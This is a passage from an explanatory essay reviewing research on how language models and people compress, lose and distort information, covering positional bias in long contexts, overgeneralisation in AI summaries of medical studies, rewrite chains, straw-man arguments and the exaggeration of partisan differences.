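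The problem is also easier to fix in a machine than in a person. Wang and colleagues had a small language model read each of the user's messages and copy any lasting instruction into a separate list, which the software attached to the summary. This preserved more than 90% of the instructions. In a test where the agent chose between obeying and disobeying, compliance rose from about 54%, little better than chance, to 93–96%. The system still summarised everything else, so it could abstract heavily while keeping most of the user's instructions.

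### The middle of a long text

A model can also overlook text that is still in its context window. People who study a list remember the beginning and end best, so their recall plotted against position forms a U-shaped curve. In 2023 researchers found a similar curve in language models, which used information at the beginning or end of a long text better than information in the middle.

The resemblance need not come from human text. In *Lost in the Middle*, Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025) trained small models from scratch on lists of 64 randomly chosen nouns. Models trained to recall the whole list tended to start from its beginning, while those trained to recall only the last few words did best with the most recent ones. When the researchers trained models on both tasks together, the smaller ones produced the U-shaped curve. The training data contained no ordinary sentences, so the models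 could not have picked up the pattern from human writing.

Salvatore and colleagues see the curve as an adaptation to competing demands on memory, much as some psychologists do in people. The model's design also matters, since a model that reads in both directions showed no preference for the beginning, unlike those that read only forwards. The largest model in the study, with about a billion weights, recalled almost everything despite the mixed training, but still tended to start recalling from one end or the other.

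*Lost in the Middle at Birth* (2026) places the cause even earlier, before any training. It argues mathematically that the transformer, the standard design for language models, makes the middle of a text less influential from the start. In a small model, this U-shaped pattern persisted through the first 100 steps of training. That is a tiny part of training, and weaker influence need not mean wrong answers. But if either explanation is right, models can have a curve similar to people's without having acquired it from them.

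Whether the problem persists depends on the model and the task. *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026) reviews evidence that some models favour the beginning of a text and others the end, and that position makes little difference in some practical searches. In the compaction tests, instructions near the end of the text were generally retained best, and retention did not follow a U-shaped curve.

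Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*, tested nine models by placing a school mathematics problem at the end or in the middle of a long text. MiMo-v2-Flash had one of the largest drops. When the text was 64,000 tokens long and filled with other problems and their solutions, it solved 96% of the problems at the end and 8% of those in the middle. Its successor, MiMo-V2.5-Pro, still scored 32 percentage points lower in the middle than at the end, but three other newer models dropped by four points or less.

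The same newer models did much worse when the surrounding problems had no solutions. The table shows how their accuracy changed when the problem being tested moved from the end to the middle of a text of only 8,000 tokens. Each condition had 50 problems, so each problem changes accuracy by two percentage points.

| Model | Among solved problems | Among unsolved problems |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | −2 points | −32 points |
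| GLM-5.1 | 0 | −36 points |
| Kimi-K2.6 | +2 points | −20 points |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | −8 points | −56 points |

Adding a second copy of the problem at the end brought accuracy back to within four points of its usual level, so the models could solve the problems. In the five older models, 76% of the wrong answers for problems in the middle matched the answer to one of the surrounding problems, compared with 22% for problems at the end. Many of these errors may therefore have come from solving the wrong problem, an easy mistake to make in a text full of unanswered questions.

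When the surrounding text was encyclopedia articles and news, the problem's position made almost no difference to the five older models at 8,000 tokens. Three were still unaffected at 64,000 tokens, while the smallest, Qwen 2.5-7B, lost 30 points. The experiment did not place problems at the beginning, so it cannot show whether any of these models has the full U-shaped curve. People show that curve on ordinary study lists, without dozens of competing questions to distract them.

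## Do AI summaries overstate findings more than human ones?

A drug trial can show that a treatment worked for certain patients, at a certain dose and for a certain time. Summarising this as "the treatment works" leaves out those limits. In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten language models with the original scientific texts to find out how often the models do this. Utrecht University's suggestion that chatbots may inherit a tendency to exaggerate is based on this study.

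The texts were 100 abstracts from leading medical journals, 100 abstracts from journals such as *Nature* and *Science*, and 100 full medical articles. Two researchers judged whether each text and each summary drew a restricted or a broad conclusion. A third, who did not know which texts came from models, judged 100 of them and largely agreed.

### Three ways to widen a claim

A summary can drop the numbers and limits from a claim, so that a finding about particular people becomes one about a whole category. In one trial, weekly doses of 0.75 or 1.5 mg of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Llama 3.3 70B, a Meta model, described the drug as an effective and safe treatment option for such patients. A summary can also change the past tense to the present. In another study, drinking caffeinated coffee did not result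 in significantly more early heartbeats than avoiding caffeine. ChatGPT-3.5 wrote that coffee does not significantly increase them, which turns a result about the people in the experiment into one about coffee drinkers in general. A summary can also turn a description into advice. One abstract mentioned only "immediate implications for government communicators", but Claude 2 wrote that they should consider more formal designs.

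The table shows how often summaries of the 100 medical abstracts contained a broad conclusion. The simple prompt just asked for a summary, the systematic prompt told the model to take a deep breath and work step by step, and the accuracy prompt told it not to introduce inaccuracies. Only 20% of the abstracts themselves contained a broad conclusion.

| Model | Simple prompt | Systematic prompt | Accuracy prompt |
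|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34% | 37% | 46% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 50% | 56% |
| Llama 2 70B | 51% | – | – |
| Claude 2 | 19% | – | – |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 75% | 80% |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41% | – | – |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89% | 76% | 93% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 39% | 24% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40% | – | – |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 68% | 87% |

The newer models, from ChatGPT-4o down, mostly did worse than the older ones. Meta's two models give the cleanest comparison because the researchers used the same settings for both. The rate of broad summaries rose from 51% in the older model to 89% in the newer one. OpenAI's models went from 34% to 65%, then back to 41% with ChatGPT-4.5. Peters and Chin-Yee single out Claude as faithful because none of its three versions differed significantly from the abstracts, but its rate also rose with each version. Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced only one broad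 summary fewer than ChatGPT-4.5, which they count among the models that overgeneralise, though the two results fall on either side of the conventional threshold for statistical significance.

A model that was merely careless would be about as likely to narrow a broad claim as to widen a restricted one. Claude 2 fits this pattern. Across all 200 abstracts, it widened 10 of the 92 restricted conclusions and narrowed 13 of the 108 broad ones. But in the medical abstracts, Llama 3.3 widened 71 of the 80 restricted conclusions and narrowed only two of the 20 broad ones.

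Across the models, asking for accuracy nearly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion compared with the simple prompt, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved. Peters and Chin-Yee compare this to telling people not to think of a pink elephant. A model might also respond to a request for accuracy as if it were a request for definite statements. The study tested neither explanation.

Temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks each word, also mattered. At temperature 0, where a model nearly always picks its most likely next word, the odds of a broad conclusion were 76% lower than at 0.7, the setting many people assume ChatGPT uses. This counts against any explanation in which training makes the broad version a model's most likely wording, because that wording should be most common at temperature 0.

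### Models against medical experts

The human summaries of the 100 full articles came from *NEJM Journal Watch*, where experts summarise new research for clinicians. The odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts' summaries of the same articles (95% interval 3.06 to 7.70). The experts' summaries did not differ significantly from the articles in this respect.

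An odds ratio compares odds, which are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not. A ratio of 4.85 therefore does not mean that broad conclusions were 4.85 times as common. If 30% of the experts' summaries had contained a broad conclusion, about 68% of the models' summaries would have, a little more than twice as many.

The ratio also averages over very different models. The study's regression results imply a ratio of about 2 for GPT-4 Turbo when the researchers accessed it directly, and between 3 and 6.5 in three runs through the ChatGPT website. The implied ratio is 17 for ChatGPT-4o and 29 for DeepSeek. Four of the six sets of summaries came from GPT-4 Turbo, so the average understates the gap for the newer models.

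### Is a cautious abstract the right standard?

In *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, Grawitch objects that both standards of comparison are unusually cautious. Scientists write abstracts to be brief and defensible, and they usually go further in the discussion section of the same article. *Journal Watch* is a specialised digest for clinicians. Readers often want a summary to explain what a finding means, which takes some generalising. Grawitch accepts that the models departed from the wording of the abstracts, but argues that the study cannot distinguish exaggeration from ordinary scientific inference.

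The study's figures give this objection some support. Peters and Chin-Yee break down the older models' errors by type, and in all eight conditions the total number of overgeneralised summaries equals the number that moved from past to present tense. This is unsurprising, because generic claims are in the present tense by definition and advice usually is too. The headline figure therefore comes close to measuring whether a summary put a finding in the present tense.

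Some of these changes are trivial. DeepSeek's summary of a study of weight-loss surgery kept the patients, the comparison and the outcome, but still counted as an overgeneralisation because it changed "was associated" with less cancer to "is associated". Other changes matter more. One abstract concluded that a vein operation was safe and feasible for patients with no conventional surgical options. DeepSeek's summary described the operation as safe and effective, and added that it offered "significant benefits" in survival without amputation.

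The objection is weaker against the comparison with *Journal Watch*. Its experts worked from the same articles and also wrote to be useful, but they broadened the conclusions little if at all. A summary can evidently be helpful without overgeneralising, though most people who write about science are not medical experts writing for other doctors.

### How broadly scientists write

Scientists generalise too, much more in some journals than in others. Broad conclusions appeared in only 20 of the 100 medical abstracts but in 88 of the 100 from *Nature*, *Science* and two journals of psychology and human behaviour. House style probably explains part of the difference, since leading medical journals prefer the past tense. The older models added almost no broad conclusions to the second group. With the simple prompt, between 83 and 91 of their summaries of those 100 abstracts contained one. Nearly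 all their net overgeneralising came from the medical abstracts, where the human writers had been more careful.

The study did not assess whether the scientists' own broad conclusions were justified. *Generics in science communication* (Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which many scientists made unquantified claims about whole categories from small, unrepresentative samples. Peters and Chin-Yee cite other work which found that science reporters often exaggerate. University press offices also have more to gain from a bold claim than *Journal Watch* does, so the gap might be smaller, or even disappear, if the models were compared with press releases.

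### "Was" and "is" in newer models

The tense of a finding modestly affects how widely people think it applies. Peters and colleagues had 432 people, ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 rate, on a five-point scale, how widely research conclusions apply when worded in three ways. For example, one version said that statins reduce the risk of serious heart problems, another put this in the past tense, and a third added "might" or "the study suggests". The unqualified present tense scored 0.36 points higher on average than the past tense.

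Biomedical researchers rated the unqualified claims 0.48 points lower than laypeople did, and psychologists rated them 0.32 lower. ChatGPT-5 rated them 0.25 points higher than laypeople did, and DeepSeek 0.53 higher. Both models also treated the past tense as less of a restriction than laypeople did. If "was" and "is" are nearly equivalent to a model, then in rate-distortion terms it loses almost nothing by swapping them. Peters and colleagues caution that these ratings show patterns in a model's responses, not beliefs.

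They also asked people and models for the best way to word a statistically significant result of medium size. ChatGPT-5 chose the unqualified present tense 52% of the time, compared with 6% for people. One of its reasons was that hedging "can dilute the message". DeepSeek had interpreted unqualified claims most broadly, but it mostly preferred "this study suggests", as people did, so how broadly a model interprets claims evidently doesn't determine how it words them.

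There is little evidence on summaries by newer models. Grawitch gave ChatGPT 5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 the three prompts from the 2025 study, and they did not reliably overgeneralise. But he used only one article and calls his test anecdotal. In contrast, *From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026) reports that language models still distort how certain a text is when they rewrite it. Neither repeats the original test, so the finding that newer models do worse applies only to models released up to early 2025.

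Summaries can also contain errors that this test does not measure, such as invented details. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) cites studies in which models' summaries contained fewer of these than human ones, although it questions whether summarising is a solved problem. A model could invent fewer details than a person and still overstate findings more.

### Summaries of summaries

Many texts reach their readers after several rewrites. Acerbi and Stubbersfield (2023), in *Large language models show human-like content biases in transmission chain experiments*, had an early version of ChatGPT summarise stories from five experiments on people. For each story, it then summarised its own summary, and then summarised that second summary.

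ChatGPT's summaries kept the kinds of detail that people keep. In a story about a dinner party, they were more likely to keep the wife's cooking than her night out with friends, which fits the stereotype of a wife less well. They also kept unpleasant events more often than pleasant ones, and a warning that a running shoe could cause sprained ankles more often than a remark about its smell. When a man took an old woman's bag, the summaries tended to describe him as a thief, as human retellings do. The effects ranged from about 6 percentage points for stereotypical details to 52 for threats.

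Acerbi and Stubbersfield attribute these preferences to the training text, since a model did not evolve to notice threats. In the human experiment, people at first retained details that broke the stereotype better than those that fit it, and only later did this reverse, whereas ChatGPT favoured the stereotype from the first summary.

In *Humans create more novelty than ChatGPT when asked to retell a story*, Breithaupt, Otenen and colleagues (2024) had people and ChatGPT retell 116 short stories three times each. ChatGPT made most of its changes in the first retelling, while people kept changing the stories, and 55–60% of the words and concepts in each human retelling were new. In one story, a lonely old man pesters his neighbours about politics while his wife is away looking after their grandchild, and the neighbours say they have work to do. By the third human retelling, the couple fight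 over politics and the wife prefers to be with her grandson. ChatGPT's third version keeps the original situation, but the neighbours "decline due to work", with no hint that work was an excuse.

The people had to retell the story from memory after it had left the screen, while ChatGPT still had it in its context window. They might have invented much less if they could have looked back at the text.

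Models' texts can also change considerably over longer chains. Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, had six models rewrite texts 50 times and tracked how toxic, positive, difficult and long the texts became. For each property they fitted a line,

value after 50 rewrites = I + s × starting value.

When s is between −1 and 1, repeating the chain brings the value ever closer to I/(1 − s), called the attractor. Suppose I is 0.3 and s is 0.4, so the attractor is 0.5. A text that starts at 0 moves to 0.3 after 50 rewrites and 0.42 after 100, while one that starts at 1 moves to 0.7 and then 0.58. The formula has the same form as the weighted average in the category-adjustment model of human memory, with the attractor in place of the category mean.

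Perez and colleagues found an attractor for every model, task and property. The attractors were weakest when the models only had to rephrase a text and strongest when they had to continue it. They also differed between models. GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 8B made texts shorter on average, while GPT-4o mini and Mixtral 8x7B made them longer. If the models had all inherited one human tendency, we would expect them to agree more.

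Unlike that study, *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (Mohamed, Geng and colleagues, 2025) checked facts, mainly by having models translate English texts into another language and back up to 100 times. Going through French did little damage, but going through Thai did a lot. In one news item, a lorry driver was fined because slabs fell off his vehicle and wrecked a car. After 100 rounds through Thai, the text described a small car receiving $50,000 in compensation after a rock hit it and caused an explosion.

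These models were small, and Mohamed and colleagues suspect that they were trained on too little Thai. If so, the errors would come more from weak language skills than from keeping the gist. But the models also lost facts when they rephrased English texts without translating them. Stricter instructions and a temperature close to zero reduced the loss in the translation chains.

### What disappears along the chain

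*Lost Before Translation* (2026) reports that when text passed through a chain of models, places, organisations and key people were kept, while hedges, quotations and qualifiers quickly disappeared. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, the wording of medical reports became more certain over repeated paraphrases, even though the overall meaning stayed close to the original by the usual measure of similarity.

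Summaries do sometimes keep hedges, however. *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (2026) found that summaries of Japanese medical videos mainly lost conversational hedges, while formal hedges stayed about as common or became slightly more so. Peters and Chin-Yee also noticed that overgeneralised summaries often contained words such as "may" and "suggests". Such words can make a summary sound cautious even when it omits the dose, the patients and the length of the trial.

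When people summarise research in a chain, they seem to lose different information than models do. *Message Distortion in Information Cascades* (2019) reports that the studies' outcomes and conclusions suffered most, while minor details often became prominent. A chain of models may instead keep a finding but lose its limits. This comparison is rough because the experiments used different texts and measures.

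The choice of measure may also explain conflicting results on whether asking models to be accurate helps. In *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025), models playing the telephone game preserved a message better when they were told to be accurate. That experiment compared embeddings of whole messages, which a change from "was" to "is" would hardly affect. An instruction to be accurate could therefore help a model keep the main facts and still make it overstate how widely they apply.

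### Do models compress meaning more than people?

Overstatement would be easier to understand if models compressed meaning more heavily than people do. Shani and colleagues drew that conclusion from their comparison of embeddings with human categories. They gave each way of grouping items a cost,

cost = complexity + β × distortion.

Complexity is the number of bits of information that knowing an item's group gives about which item it is. Identifying one item out of eight takes three bits and identifying one out of four takes two, so dividing eight items into two groups of four has a complexity of one bit. Distortion represents lost meaning and is the average squared distance between an item's embedding and the centre of its group. The researchers set β, the weight on distortion, to 1.

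Suppose eight animals have embeddings on a line, with four fish-like ones at 1, 2, 2 and 3 and four land mammals at 11, 12, 12 and 13. Splitting them into those two groups gives a complexity of 1 and a distortion of 0.5, for a total of 1.5, where lower is better. Putting all eight in one group gives a total of 25.5, and giving each its own group gives 3. Now suppose the animal at 3 is a whale. Its embedding is near those of the fish, perhaps because texts mention both in connection with the sea, but people group it with the mammals. Grouping it their way raises the total to about 9.4.

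An algorithm grouped each model's embeddings, and the resulting groups were always more compact than the human categories. The researchers think people keep less compact categories because these are more useful for flexible thinking.

But the comparison favours the models, because the distances come from their own embeddings and the algorithm works by making those same distances small. Human categories would almost certainly have scored worse however people think, as in the whale example. A fairer test would also measure how far apart the items are for people.

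The models' weak match with human judgements of typicality does not have this problem, so it is better evidence that the models lose distinctions within a category. They might also lose the distinction between patients in general and patients like those in a trial, though a test of single words cannot show this. Model size did not explain the results either, since a model with 340 million weights matched human categories at least as well as models a hundred times larger.

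### A copied error, an amplified one or a different one?

If models copied scientists, their summaries should be about as broad as scientists' own writing. Of the 200 abstracts that Peters and Chin-Yee used, 54% drew broad conclusions. A model that leaned towards this average would broaden the cautious medical conclusions and narrow some of the others. Llama 2 did roughly this, with broad conclusions in 51% of its medical summaries and 83% of the rest. But ChatGPT-4o and Llama 3.3 drew broad conclusions in between 65% and 93% of their medical summaries, well above the 54% average. Popular science writing may be broader than abstracts, so these models might still be copying some human writers. But they overgeneralised more than the scientists and experts in the study.

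Peters and Chin-Yee suspect that models overstate findings partly because the people who rate their answers may prefer confident statements that apply widely, so training would reward overstatement. This is plausible, but they did not test it, and it does not obviously explain the improvement at temperature 0.

Forgetting is a poor explanation, because the models had the abstract in their context windows. In this respect, their error is less like false recall than like that of a scientist who writes "statins reduce risk" with the data at hand. Claude 2 condensed the same abstracts without making them broader overall, so abstraction does not inevitably produce the error. The similarity to people is also weak evidence of how the models produce these claims. *Why Do LLMs Accept Generics?* (2026) warns against taking a model's agreement with people as evidence of human-like reasoning.

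The evidence suggests that the models that overgeneralised most did so more by exaggerating a human writing habit than by reproducing a human failure of memory. Editing can correct such a habit. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that developers add a hidden instruction to report results in the past tense. That would remove much of the error they measured, but it would not restore details missing from a summary, such as the dose or patient group.

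## Does summarising an opponent's view turn it into a straw man?

Summarising "the drug helped these patients" as "the drug works" makes the claim easier to refute, because a single group of patients that the drug doesn't help is now a counterexample. Broadening an opponent's claim in this way creates a straw man, even if it is unintentional. Straw men might therefore result from keeping the gist of a claim and losing its details. If so, AI systems that summarise arguments would produce them too, even without trying to win a debate.

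### Distorted, selected and invented opponents

Textbooks usually describe a straw man as a distortion of what somebody said. In *Two Forms of the Straw Man* (2006), the philosophers Robert Talisse and Scott Aikin added a form that does not distort any single argument. In this form, the critic misrepresents a whole debate by choosing a relatively weak opponent to criticise, as *How often do we (philosophy professors) commit the straw man fallacy?* (2008) explains. *Don't Feed The Trolls* (2014) gives examples of both forms and of a third, in which the critic invents the opponent.

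In the textbook kind of straw man, the critic changes the opponent's claim. For example, one philosopher suggests that the American Philosophical Association amend its system of job interviews, which is expensive and stressful for everybody. Another replies that completely abandoning the system would be a bad idea.

A weak man is an accurate but selective account of an opponent's view. For example, somebody defends locally grown food by saying that it needs less petroleum-based fertiliser, travels less far and supports local farmers. A critic shows that the savings in transport fuel are small and calls the whole movement ludicrous. The critic may well be right about the fuel, but has not answered the other two arguments.

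A hollow man is a silly position that the critic invents and attributes to vague opponents, often with the words "some say".

Summarising an opponent's view could easily distort a claim, or keep only one weak argument out of several. It can hardly produce a hollow man, where the opponent is invented, because there is no original view to summarise. That kind of invention is closer to false recall.

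Someone checking an AI system's account of a debate can catch a distorted claim by comparing the sentence with its source. This check misses a weak man, because the sentence is accurate and the problem is that the summary left out the opponent's stronger arguments. The check can't be used on a hollow man, which has no source.

*Don't Feed The Trolls* argues that misrepresenting a view is not in itself a fallacy. A music teacher who tells a student that the playing sounds like a tortured cat is exaggerating to make a useful point, and logic textbooks are full of arguments that few sensible people would make. Misrepresentation becomes a fallacy when someone uses the weak version to end a discussion too early and make the other side look incompetent. By that standard, an AI system that summarises an argument crudely has made an error, but the fallacy is not complete until a reader dismisses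 the argument because of the summary.

That reader may have no way to notice, because the only way to detect a misrepresentation is to know the correct version, as Aikin and Casey (2017) point out in *Straw man*. Oswald and Lewiński (2014), in *Pragmatics, cognitive heuristics and the straw man fallacy*, explain that people judge what they hear partly by whether they trust the speaker and whether the message is consistent. These checks usually work, but a consistent and mistaken account from a trusted source can pass both. Oswald and Lewiński add that the speaker's intention makes no difference to how the hearer processes a fallacy. A straw man from a machine without motives could therefore mislead people as effectively as one from a dishonest debater.

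### Rounding to the familiar

Suppose somebody proposes a tax on the value of land but not the buildings on it. A listener summarises this as "a property tax" and objects that it would discourage building. This is a fair objection to an ordinary property tax, which goes up when the owner builds something. It doesn't apply to the proposal, because a tax on land alone stays the same whatever the owner builds.

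The listener has made a conceptual rounding error, which means treating a new idea as identical to a familiar one that only partly overlaps with it. On the compression account, people do this because keeping many similar ideas apart takes effort and memory. In calculations by Bates and Jacobs, a system with little capacity similarly reconstructed each item close to the centre of the nearest group.

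The listener may not have compressed anything, however. Some people hear the words "tax" and "land", stop listening, and give an opinion they formed years ago, sometimes called a cached thought. This looks the same as rounding but needs a different remedy. Writing down how the view differs from a familiar one can keep people from losing a distinction they understood, but it can't help those who stopped listening before they noticed it. They would do better to check, whenever an idea seems familiar, that it is the one they already know.

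Rounding can also be useful. People who propose ideas have reasons to present them as new, and many supposedly new ideas are old ones under another name, so lumping them together saves time. Whether this does any harm depends on what the listener says next. The complaint that some owners have valuable land but little income remains valid after rounding because it applies to both taxes, while the complaint about building applies to only one of them.

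Rounding does more damage when the simplified version spreads. In *When Ideas Round to False*, Drexler describes how this happened to molecular manufacturing, a field he has long defended. The original proposal was to use tiny machines to guide molecules into chemical reactions, roughly as enzymes do. In the popular press it became a plan for tiny robots with fingers that pick up and stack single atoms. Chemists rightly said that such robots were impossible, and according to Drexler this discredited the original proposal too. He describes experts who become the most effective opponents of a true idea by repeatedly refuting a false version of it.

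Drexler, who is a party to this dispute, complains that most critics rejected something other than what he proposed. He cites a committee convened by the US National Academy of Sciences, which found in 2006 that the technical arguments relied on accepted science. But the committee also called the devices "as-yet unrealizable", so better-informed critics might still have rejected the proposal.

### Why would the familiar version be weaker?

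Rounding explains why a listener replaces an unfamiliar idea with a familiar one, but not why the replacement should be easier to refute. If the proposal had been a tax on buildings alone, rounding it to an ordinary property tax would have made it look better, because a tax on buildings alone discourages building more. In the earlier fish example, compression similarly shortened the long fish and lengthened the short ones. A forgetful listener should likewise weaken strong arguments and improve weak ones.

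People do sometimes improve an argument, and *Don't Feed The Trolls* calls the result an iron man. In one of its cases, a US politician falsely claimed in an interview that Ronald Reagan had never raised taxes. A blogger defended the politician by pointing out that taxes were lower overall after Reagan's presidency, which is a much better claim, and accused the interviewer of dishonesty. The improvement made the interviewer's accurate criticism look like an attack on a straw man.

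If people produce straw men more often than iron men, one obvious possible reason is motive, since a debater gains from having a weak opponent. Another is which versions of the opponent's view a person already remembers.

Suppose arguments have a strength from 0 to 10, and somebody who half remembers an argument mixes it with similar ones they have met before, giving a weight of 0.75 to the argument itself and 0.25 to the average of the others. A reader who knows the position from its best defenders, whose arguments average 7, will remember an argument of strength 7 as a 7. A reader who knows it from its critics, whose versions average 3, will remember the same argument as a 6. The second reader has an equally good memory and need not be hostile. Drexler thinks false versions often spread faster than true ones because they are simpler. If so, many people will have met mostly weak versions,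 and a language model may have picked up a similar mix from its training text.

A summary can also create a straw man by dropping a claim's conditions, even without a motive or a bad stock. Drexler's example is the claim that markets allocate resources efficiently when there is competition, prices are transparent and outsiders do not bear the costs. A summary might say only that markets allocate resources efficiently. Pollution refutes this short version but not the original. A claim without conditions implies the same claim with them, so it can never be more probable. Dropping a condition can therefore make a claim easier to refute, but never harder.

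Dropping other details makes a claim harder to refute, as when "prices will fall by 4% in March" becomes "prices will fall". Whether a summary makes an argument easier or harder to refute therefore depends on which details the summariser drops. The models that overgeneralised medical research dropped details that limit a claim. If they do the same to an opponent's argument, they will tend to make it easier to refute.

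A summary also weakens a position by leaving out reasons. Suppose a policy has three independent arguments in its favour, each sufficient alone and each with a 50% chance of being sound. The chance that at least one is sound is 87.5%. If a summary includes only one of them, the reader sees a case with a 50% chance of being sound. Most people probably remember the reasons for their own views in more detail than the reasons for their opponents' views, so they would mainly leave out their opponents' reasons.

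### How far apart do people think the two sides are?

Experiments that include people with no side to defend can help separate motive from the other explanations. Robinson, Keltner and colleagues (1995), in *Actual Versus Assumed Differences in Construal*, asked Stanford students about the 1986 death of Michael Griffith, a young Black man who was hit by a car while running from a group of white men in Howard Beach, New York. The students read a one-page account of the case and rated how true they thought various statements about it were. They also estimated the average ratings of the liberals and of the conservatives in the study.

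The researchers converted the ratings to scores from 0 (the interpretation most hostile to the victim) to 100 (the one most hostile to his pursuers). The gaps in the table may differ slightly from the differences between the scores because of rounding.

| | Liberals' average | Conservatives' average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual scores | 63.2 | 54.2 | 8.9 |
| Estimates by 23 liberals | 68.9 | 32.3 | 36.5 |
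| Estimates by 20 conservatives | 72.9 | 36.8 | 36.0 |
| Estimates by 16 neutral students | 74.1 | 33.3 | 40.8 |

All three groups thought the gap was at least four times its real size. The neutral students' estimate was the largest, and conservatives were nearly as wrong about other conservatives as liberals were. None of the 20 conservatives was as hostile to the victim as conservatives expected the average conservative to be. These results suggest that motive was not the main cause, since it should have made people exaggerate their opponents' views much more than their own side's and left the neutral students the most accurate.

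Robinson and colleagues explain this by what they call naive realism, people's belief that they see the facts as they are while others see them through an ideology. The students rated their own judgements as less affected by political beliefs than the judgements of either side. The students seem to have inferred what a conservative would think about the case from what they knew of conservatism, and so missed how mixed most conservatives' views were. In the terms of the five-step argument, they filled a gap with what they expected.

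The samples were small and came from one mostly liberal campus. The researchers could not rule out that some students had described an extreme partisan, although the instructions asked for the average. Students also did not exaggerate every disagreement. In a companion study on abortion, both sides slightly underestimated how much they disagreed about whether new restrictions would lead to more birth control and more adoptions. None of these students was trying to win an argument, so motive may matter more in a real debate.

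Which side a person is on can also affect which disagreements they exaggerate. *Misperceptions in Intergroup Conflict* reports that partisans saw more disagreement about the values central to their own ideology than about those central to their opponents'. For example, a person who cares most about liberty would tend to overestimate how far opponents reject it. This would make the opponents look worse than if the person exaggerated all disagreements equally, because they would seem to oppose something obviously good.

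### A formula for exaggeration

Compression like that in the fish example does not predict these results. Pulling every conservative towards the average conservative leaves that average unchanged, while pulling every student towards the average of all students would make the two sides look more alike. A summary exaggerates the gap only if it gives more weight to whatever distinguishes one group from the other. This may come naturally once there are two groups, since Van Boven, Judd and Sherman (2012) cite earlier research in which sorting people into categories made the differences between the categories seem larger.

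Jeoung, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Examining the Alignment of Large Language Models Through Representative Heuristics*, tested language models with a mathematical version of this idea from economics. A trait is representative of a group when it is much more common there than in a comparison group. About 10% of people of Irish descent have red hair, compared with less than 2% of people worldwide. Because red hair is more than five times as common in people of Irish descent, it comes to mind as typically Irish, although about nine in ten of them do not have it.

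For opinions on a numerical scale, the model gives

believed mean = (1 + γ) × own group's mean − γ × other group's mean,

where "own group" is the group that somebody is judging and γ (gamma) measures the exaggeration. Suppose that the true means of two parties on a seven-point scale are 5 and 3, and that γ is 0.5. The believed mean of the first party is 1.5 × 5 − 0.5 × 3 = 6, and that of the second is 1.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 5 = 2. The believed gap is 4 points, twice the real gap. Put another way, each party seems more extreme than it is by γ times the real gap. With γ at 0 the beliefs are accurate, and with γ below 0 the parties seem closer together than they are.

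The formula exaggerates only real differences, so the resulting stereotype has what psychologists call a kernel of truth. It also moves both groups by the same distance, which does not fit the Howard Beach results. Liberals' estimates in that case imply a γ of about 0.6 for their own side but 2.4 for conservatives. The formula describes the exaggeration, but something else must explain why it was uneven.

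### What language models believed about the parties

Jeoung and colleagues used ten questions from a long-running survey of American voters. In one, voters placed themselves on a scale from 1, for a government health insurance plan, to 7, for private insurance. Voters also placed each party on the scale, and the researchers asked six language models released in 2023 and 2024 to place the parties too.

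| Who placed the parties | Average γ | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.44 | 1.16 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.59 | 2.19 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.76 | 1.75 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.86 | 1.74 |
| GPT-4 | 0.89 | 0.71 |
| GPT-3.5 | 1.66 | 0.86 |
| Gemini Pro | 1.66 | 1.03 |

Every model exaggerated more than people did. The models generally made Republicans look too conservative and Democrats too liberal. They exaggerated both sides, as the neutral students did, so a preference for one party would not explain the pattern.

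The averages are less reliable than they look. γ varied a great deal between questions, as the standard deviations show, and it can be large even when the mistake is tiny. If the true means are 4.1 and 3.9, believing them to be 4.4 and 3.6 gives a γ of 1.5, although each belief is wrong by only 0.3 points. A few questions on which the parties nearly agree could therefore raise a model's average considerably.

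The two survey questions also asked about different things. The true means came from voters who placed themselves, while people and models placed "the Democratic Party" or "the Republican Party". A party's politicians and platform may be further from the centre than its voters are. Some of the apparent exaggeration may therefore be accurate, and a model that had read a lot about party platforms might score worse than a person who had not. This problem affects both the models' γ and people's γ, but not necessarily equally.

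Jeoung and colleagues then tried three prompts based on the finding that people can correct this kind of error once they are aware of it. One prompt explained the error before asking the question. Another asked the model to give reasons for its answer. The third showed the model its first answer and the explanation, then asked for a revised answer.

They scored the prompts with a different measure, κ (kappa). To calculate it, they took the answer that a model considers most distinctive of Republicans, and divided how many times more likely the model thinks Republicans are than Democrats to give that answer by the share of Republicans who really give it. If a model thinks Republicans are 20 times more likely to give an answer, and 25% of Republicans give it, κ is 80. A high κ means that a model treats an uncommon answer as distinctive of the group.

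On the voter survey, GPT-4's κ fell from 115 to between 25 and 33, depending on the prompt. All the prompts also lowered κ in Llama 2, GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro. The voters' own answers gave a κ of about 18. But Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, the two newest models, had a κ of about 11 without any special prompt. The prompts barely changed Qwen2.5's κ, and explaining the error to Llama 3 raised its κ to 17.

A lower κ does not guarantee a fairer picture of the parties. Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 had a lower κ than the voters' own answers, but by γ they still placed the parties too far apart. The prompts changed how strongly the older models associated certain answers with a party, but κ does not measure whether the models' estimates of each party's average answer became more accurate.

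An exaggerated position on a scale becomes a straw man when someone uses it to reject the real one. For example, someone might ask a model for the Republican case on health insurance, get a defence of a more extreme view than most Republicans hold, and reject the Republican case on that basis. A more direct test would be to have people who hold a view grade statements of it, some written by models and some by human opponents, without knowing who wrote which.

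### "Rather than"

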